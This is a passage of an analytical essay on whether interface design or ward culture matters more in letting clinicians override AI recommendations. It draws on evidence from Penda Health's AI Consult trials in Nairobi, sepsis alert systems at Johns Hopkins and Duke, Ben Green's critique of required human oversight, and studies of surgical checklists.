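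Staff can also work around a good design. Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied hospitals where nurses had to scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the drug before giving it, and documented 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses scanned spare copies of wristband barcodes that staff had stuck to carts or door frames, so the scan no longer confirmed that they had the right patient. But the causes of the workarounds included equipment problems such as smudged barcodes, dead batteries and unreliable wireless connections, so the study supports better design at least as much as a change of culture.

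Workflow can be the obstacle even when clinicians are willing to use AI. *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system* (Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues, 2026) evaluated software for long-term diseases in Kiambu County, Kenya. Clinicians accepted the AI readily, and the main barrier was its poor fit with their workflow, which included paper records. The finding concerns whether clinicians use a tool, not whether they can disagree with it, but it shows how a manager could wrongly blame culture for a practical problem.

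Changing culture first is also hard, because nobody can order junior doctors to stop being afraid of a consultant in the way a manager can order a new screen. If a hospital waits for trust to develop before it fixes a dangerous default, it will keep exposing patients to that default.

### Treating them as one system

Researchers who study sociotechnical systems, which consist of people, their equipment and the way they divide the work, argue that neither design nor culture should change first. This research goes back to Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study of British coal mines. Small teams of miners had managed the whole job themselves until new machinery came with a new division of labour that split the job between shifts. The men could no longer adjust to one another's problems, and output disappointed the owners. Later researchers concluded that organisations should design the machinery and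 the work together.

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) make the same case for medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, with sepsis in children as their example. Doctors follow how a patient changes over time, but many models classify a single moment. Such a model will give the same prediction for two patients with identical measurements, even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse. Sokol and colleagues complain that so-called decision support usually gives doctors a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgement. They argue that explaining the wrong kind of prediction better won't help much, and that designers have to understand the doctor's work before they decide what to predict.

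This position explains why the same button can work differently in two hospitals. Pressing "Reject" is a quick choice for a nurse who may do it alone, but it becomes a request for permission if a physician has to agree. The position is of little help to a hospital with a limited budget, however, without an account of which changes depend on each other. For example, a button marked "following, but I disagree" requires a promise that managers won't see who pressed it, while a badly placed warning can probably be moved without one.

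### Green's objection to required oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green challenged the assumption, often shared by advocates of design and advocates of culture, that human oversight can make an AI system acceptable. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. Requiring oversight then does harm, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm while front-line staff take the blame for its mistakes.

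Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case. Under this standard, a hospital that wanted to use a sepsis model with 88% false alarms would have to show that doctors on its wards catch the errors, not just that they have the final say.

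One reply is that people sometimes do catch an AI's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call that the algorithm lacked, much as Dr Hale can see her patient's neck veins.

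Another reply is that Green's standard could delay useful tools, and some patients with sepsis would die while a hospital gathered evidence. A hospital can reduce the delay by running the software on current patients without showing clinicians its advice, but this silent trial tests only the model. Testing how clinicians respond requires showing them the advice, first in simulations and then on a few wards.

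Green's argument holds up fairly well against both replies, because Green objects to using oversight as a substitute for evidence and doesn't ask institutions to remove people from decisions. It implies that a hospital's leaders have a duty to act before either the interface or the ward's culture changes, but not that the culture has to change before the interface.

### Penda Health's AI Consult

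The most informative deployment was at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its record system. The button sent the visit notes to an OpenAI model and returned advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use of the button rose from 4% to 47% of consultations in eight months, with help from clinical champions, who promote a tool to their colleagues and help them use it.

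Clinicians used the tool often, but not necessarily well. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations at least in part, but acted on only 22% of the beneficial ones. Selective override would produce the opposite pattern. The contrast may be exaggerated, because an audit of the worst-rated recommendations found that many had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so some clinicians who seemed to follow bad advice were keeping their own wrong answer.

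Penda's second version, from January 2025, checked the notes in the background whenever a clinician moved on from a section, instead of requiring a click as before. It returned one of three signals.

| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concern | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concern | Open the advice or ignore it |
| Red pop-up | Possible danger to the patient | Acknowledge it, then change the decision or keep it |

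*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. An early version checked the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and it was embarrassing to take it back in front of the patient. Penda removed this social obstacle by changing the software to check the notes earlier. The team also made red warnings rarer, and added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

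Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at 15 clinics access to the new version. For the others, the software ran invisibly so that researchers could compare the groups. During the first month, clinicians got initial training but no further encouragement. At the start, both groups left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, although only one group could see the warnings.

From March, Penda changed how its clinics supported and monitored clinicians' use of the tool. Champions at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and gave weekly coaching. Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because advice that arrived after the patient had collected the drugs was useless.

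| Measure | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, warnings visible | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, warnings hidden | 35–40% at the start | 40% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Reduction in errors in choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |

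The reductions in the table are based on physicians' ratings of notes from clinicians with and without the tool. Korom and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the coaching and measurement. These probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much. During the first month, managers watching clinicians at work found that the software had become slow and its warnings were arriving late, so engineers brought the average response time under three seconds. Clinicians also had more practice by March. The gap between 4.3% and 12.7% could also be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts it just short of statistical significance.

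Coaching can't persuade clinicians to act on warnings that don't appear on their screens. An infant's death during the first month illustrates this limit. The software had produced several red warnings about the child's breathing and low oxygen, but Penda's team could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because red warnings did not yet appear reliably.

The coaching also aimed at agreement rather than selective override. Rejecting a red warning for a good reason raised a clinician's "left in red" rate just as not reading it did. Some rejections were probably sound, since physicians rating the notes found no significant diagnostic error in 54% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis. A clinician worried about the ranking could have edited the notes until the warning cleared. Because the advice was usually good, more agreement probably reduced errors overall, but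 Penda's figures don't show whether clinicians got better at rejecting bad advice.

The tool seemed to change habits. The share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the rest. Clinicians who saw the warnings were evidently fixing common problems before the software flagged them. Advocates of new routines would predict this, although the coaching may also have taught them to do it. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care". A new standard can help patients, but it can also make it harder for a clinician to defend an override.

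*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial that measured what happened to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025, this time with no added incentives to use it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, carried by Michigan Public, 2026).

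Family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The reviewers judged 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Clinicians rejected only 232 warnings, so they had followed the advice at least partly in at least 484 of the unjustified responses. A hospital that recorded only "accepted" or "overridden" would miss most of the unjustified responses.

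Comparing the trial with the earlier rollout does not show that the tool fails without coaching. The rollout's main results came from ratings of the notes, and in the trial, the AI group's notes were also rated better for diagnosis and treatment plans. Penda also already had regular audits and peer review. The trial began four days after the rollout ended, so many of the clinicians had probably used the tool and received coaching before.

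Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that a yellow warning had led her to listen to a baby's heart and find a likely defect. She also said the tool was "like having a superior" who comments on her work. Penda leaves every decision to the clinician, but clinicians who see the software as a superior may feel awkward contradicting it.

### Sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins and Duke

Johns Hopkins introduced its sepsis system, TREWS, at five hospitals from 2018. It showed an icon beside the patient's name instead of interrupting with a pop-up. The bedside physician or another clinician authorised to treat the patient could open a page that showed what had triggered the alert and record whether the patient had sepsis. A nurse could check the patient first and pass the alert on. Clinicians answered the same question whether they agreed or disagreed with the alert.

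Over about two years, clinicians recorded an answer for 89% of the patients with alerts, and in 62% of those cases they said that the patient did not have sepsis. They evidently kept responding even though they often disagreed with the alerts. Among patients with sepsis who went on to need a substantial course of antibiotics, and whose alert was answered within three hours, clinicians had wrongly dismissed 29% of the alerts. Wrong dismissals were more common in the evening and at night, even after the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were. This could reflect heavier workloads, which neither a better interface nor a more supportive culture would fix.

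Adams and colleagues (2022) found that adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours. The study was not randomised, so the difference may partly reflect doctors confirming easier cases faster. In interviews with 20 clinicians, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) found that staff saw TREWS as a partner rather than a replacement for their judgement. They had come to trust it mainly by using it, without knowing much about machine learning, and some worried about relying on it too much.

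Johns Hopkins prepared its staff before it switched on the alerts. Clinicians and developers visited each hospital, explained the system, recruited champions and checked the workflow while the software ran silently. A smaller group of users then tried the alerts, and after the full launch the team sent weekly emails about how staff were using them. Every hospital got both the quiet icon and this preparation, so nobody knows how TREWS would have done with only one of them.

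Staff at Duke University Hospital had largely ignored an earlier automated warning. When Sepsis Watch began in the emergency department in 2018, the hospital had specialist nurses from its rapid-response team monitor a dashboard of patients' risks. If a patient's risk was high, a nurse telephoned the emergency physician, who decided whether to treat for sepsis. The two could discuss any disagreement, and the physician could mention facts that the model didn't have.

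Elish and Watkins (2020) interviewed Duke's staff for *Repairing Innovation* and found that the nurses were doing a great deal of unplanned work. They read the patient's chart before calling a physician, because the model did not explain its score. They learned when a busy physician would tolerate a call, and how to raise a concern without seeming to give orders to someone of higher rank. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because it fixed disruptions that the new technology had caused in how people worked together.

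Duke simultaneously changed the model, the people who received its alerts and the way they passed them on. A researcher couldn't separate design from organisation there without building a different system, because the phone call both delivered the alert to the physician and created a new working relationship between nurses and physicians. Duke's experience is the best support for the sociotechnical view. It also shows that the approach required nurses with the time and tact to make the calls.

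### Surgical checklists

Surgical checklists have a longer record than clinical AI and raise the same dispute. The World Health Organization's checklist requires the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves and voice any concerns.

| Study | Setting | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
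|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues (2009) | Eight hospitals in eight countries | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues (2014) | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

After the first study made the checklist famous, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and nearly all reported using it almost every time. Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths or complications in the three months after each hospital adopted it.

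Advocates of changing culture first attribute the different results to how hospitals adopted the checklist. The original hospitals had volunteered, and local leaders introduced the checklist to their teams, whereas a surgeon in Ontario could satisfy the mandate by having somebody tick the boxes. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, argued in an editorial on the Ontario study that the checklists had probably failed because staff weren't really using them.

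But Ontario's patients were already less likely to die, so there was less room for improvement, and three months may be too short for a team to learn a new routine. The odds of death could also have fallen by as much as 20%, which would be a useful benefit. The first study may have overstated the effect, because it had no comparison hospitals and other things may have improved at the same time.

After the original eight hospitals adopted the checklist, staff's attitudes to safety improved slightly, and complications fell most where attitudes improved most. The checklist may have improved the culture, which then reduced complications, or staff may have felt better about safety because they saw fewer patients harmed. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist at two Norwegian hospitals in a randomised order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Yet they had earlier surveyed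 staff at one of the hospitals and found that the checklist had barely changed the safety culture. If both results are right, a new routine can help patients without changing attitudes much.

Almost everyone agrees that the steps on a surgical checklist are right, but to override an AI recommendation, a clinician has to decide that it is wrong. A mandate that gets surgical teams to confirm a patient's name may therefore do little for a doctor who has to override a sepsis model's recommendation.

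### Earlier, necessary or more effective

People who say that design or culture comes first may mean that it should change earlier, that nothing works without it, or that it has the larger effect. The evidence differs for each claim.

No good evidence shows whether design or culture should change first. Penda improved its software and then coached its staff, Johns Hopkins prepared its staff before showing them any alerts, and Duke redesigned the software and the jobs together. All three got clinicians to respond to AI, but none compared its order with another at similar clinics or hospitals. In a few cases, the order is common sense. Penda's coaching would have been wasted if the warnings had still been arriving late, and a hospital that can abolish an approval rule immediately has no reason to wait for a redesigned interface.

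Clinicians need both a supportive culture and a good design to override AI recommendations, but a hospital has to change only what it lacks. Neither change is therefore necessary in every hospital. In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists changed or kept their readings after the AI's alert without any reform of their departments, because they already had the authority to decide. A nurse who needs a physician's approval and expects punishment for being wrong lacks that authority, and a better interface wouldn't give it to her. Design has to change where the software carries out a recommendation before the clinician sees it, because even the most supportive hospital can't help her reject it.

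The claim about the size of the effects is the hardest to judge, because the effect of changing the design can depend on the culture, and vice versa. These invented figures show the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians override in four groups of wards.

| | Approval required | Clinician decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Old screen** | 20% | 30% |
| **New screen** | 30% | 60% |

Here each change alone adds ten percentage points, and the two together add 40. The other 20 points appear only when a ward has both changes, so it would be arbitrary to credit them to either one. A hospital that tried only the new screen would conclude that design hardly matters, but the same screen would double the rate at a hospital that had already dropped its approval rule.

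To find the real figures, researchers would have to randomly assign wards to the four combinations and have reviewers judge which recommendations were wrong. They would also have to count how many correct recommendations clinicians overrode, since a ward that rejected every recommendation would score 100% in this table. Penda could have run part of this experiment by coaching a random half of the 57 clinicians who had the tool. That trial would probably have detected only a large difference, because there were so few clinicians and colleagues shared clinics and tips.
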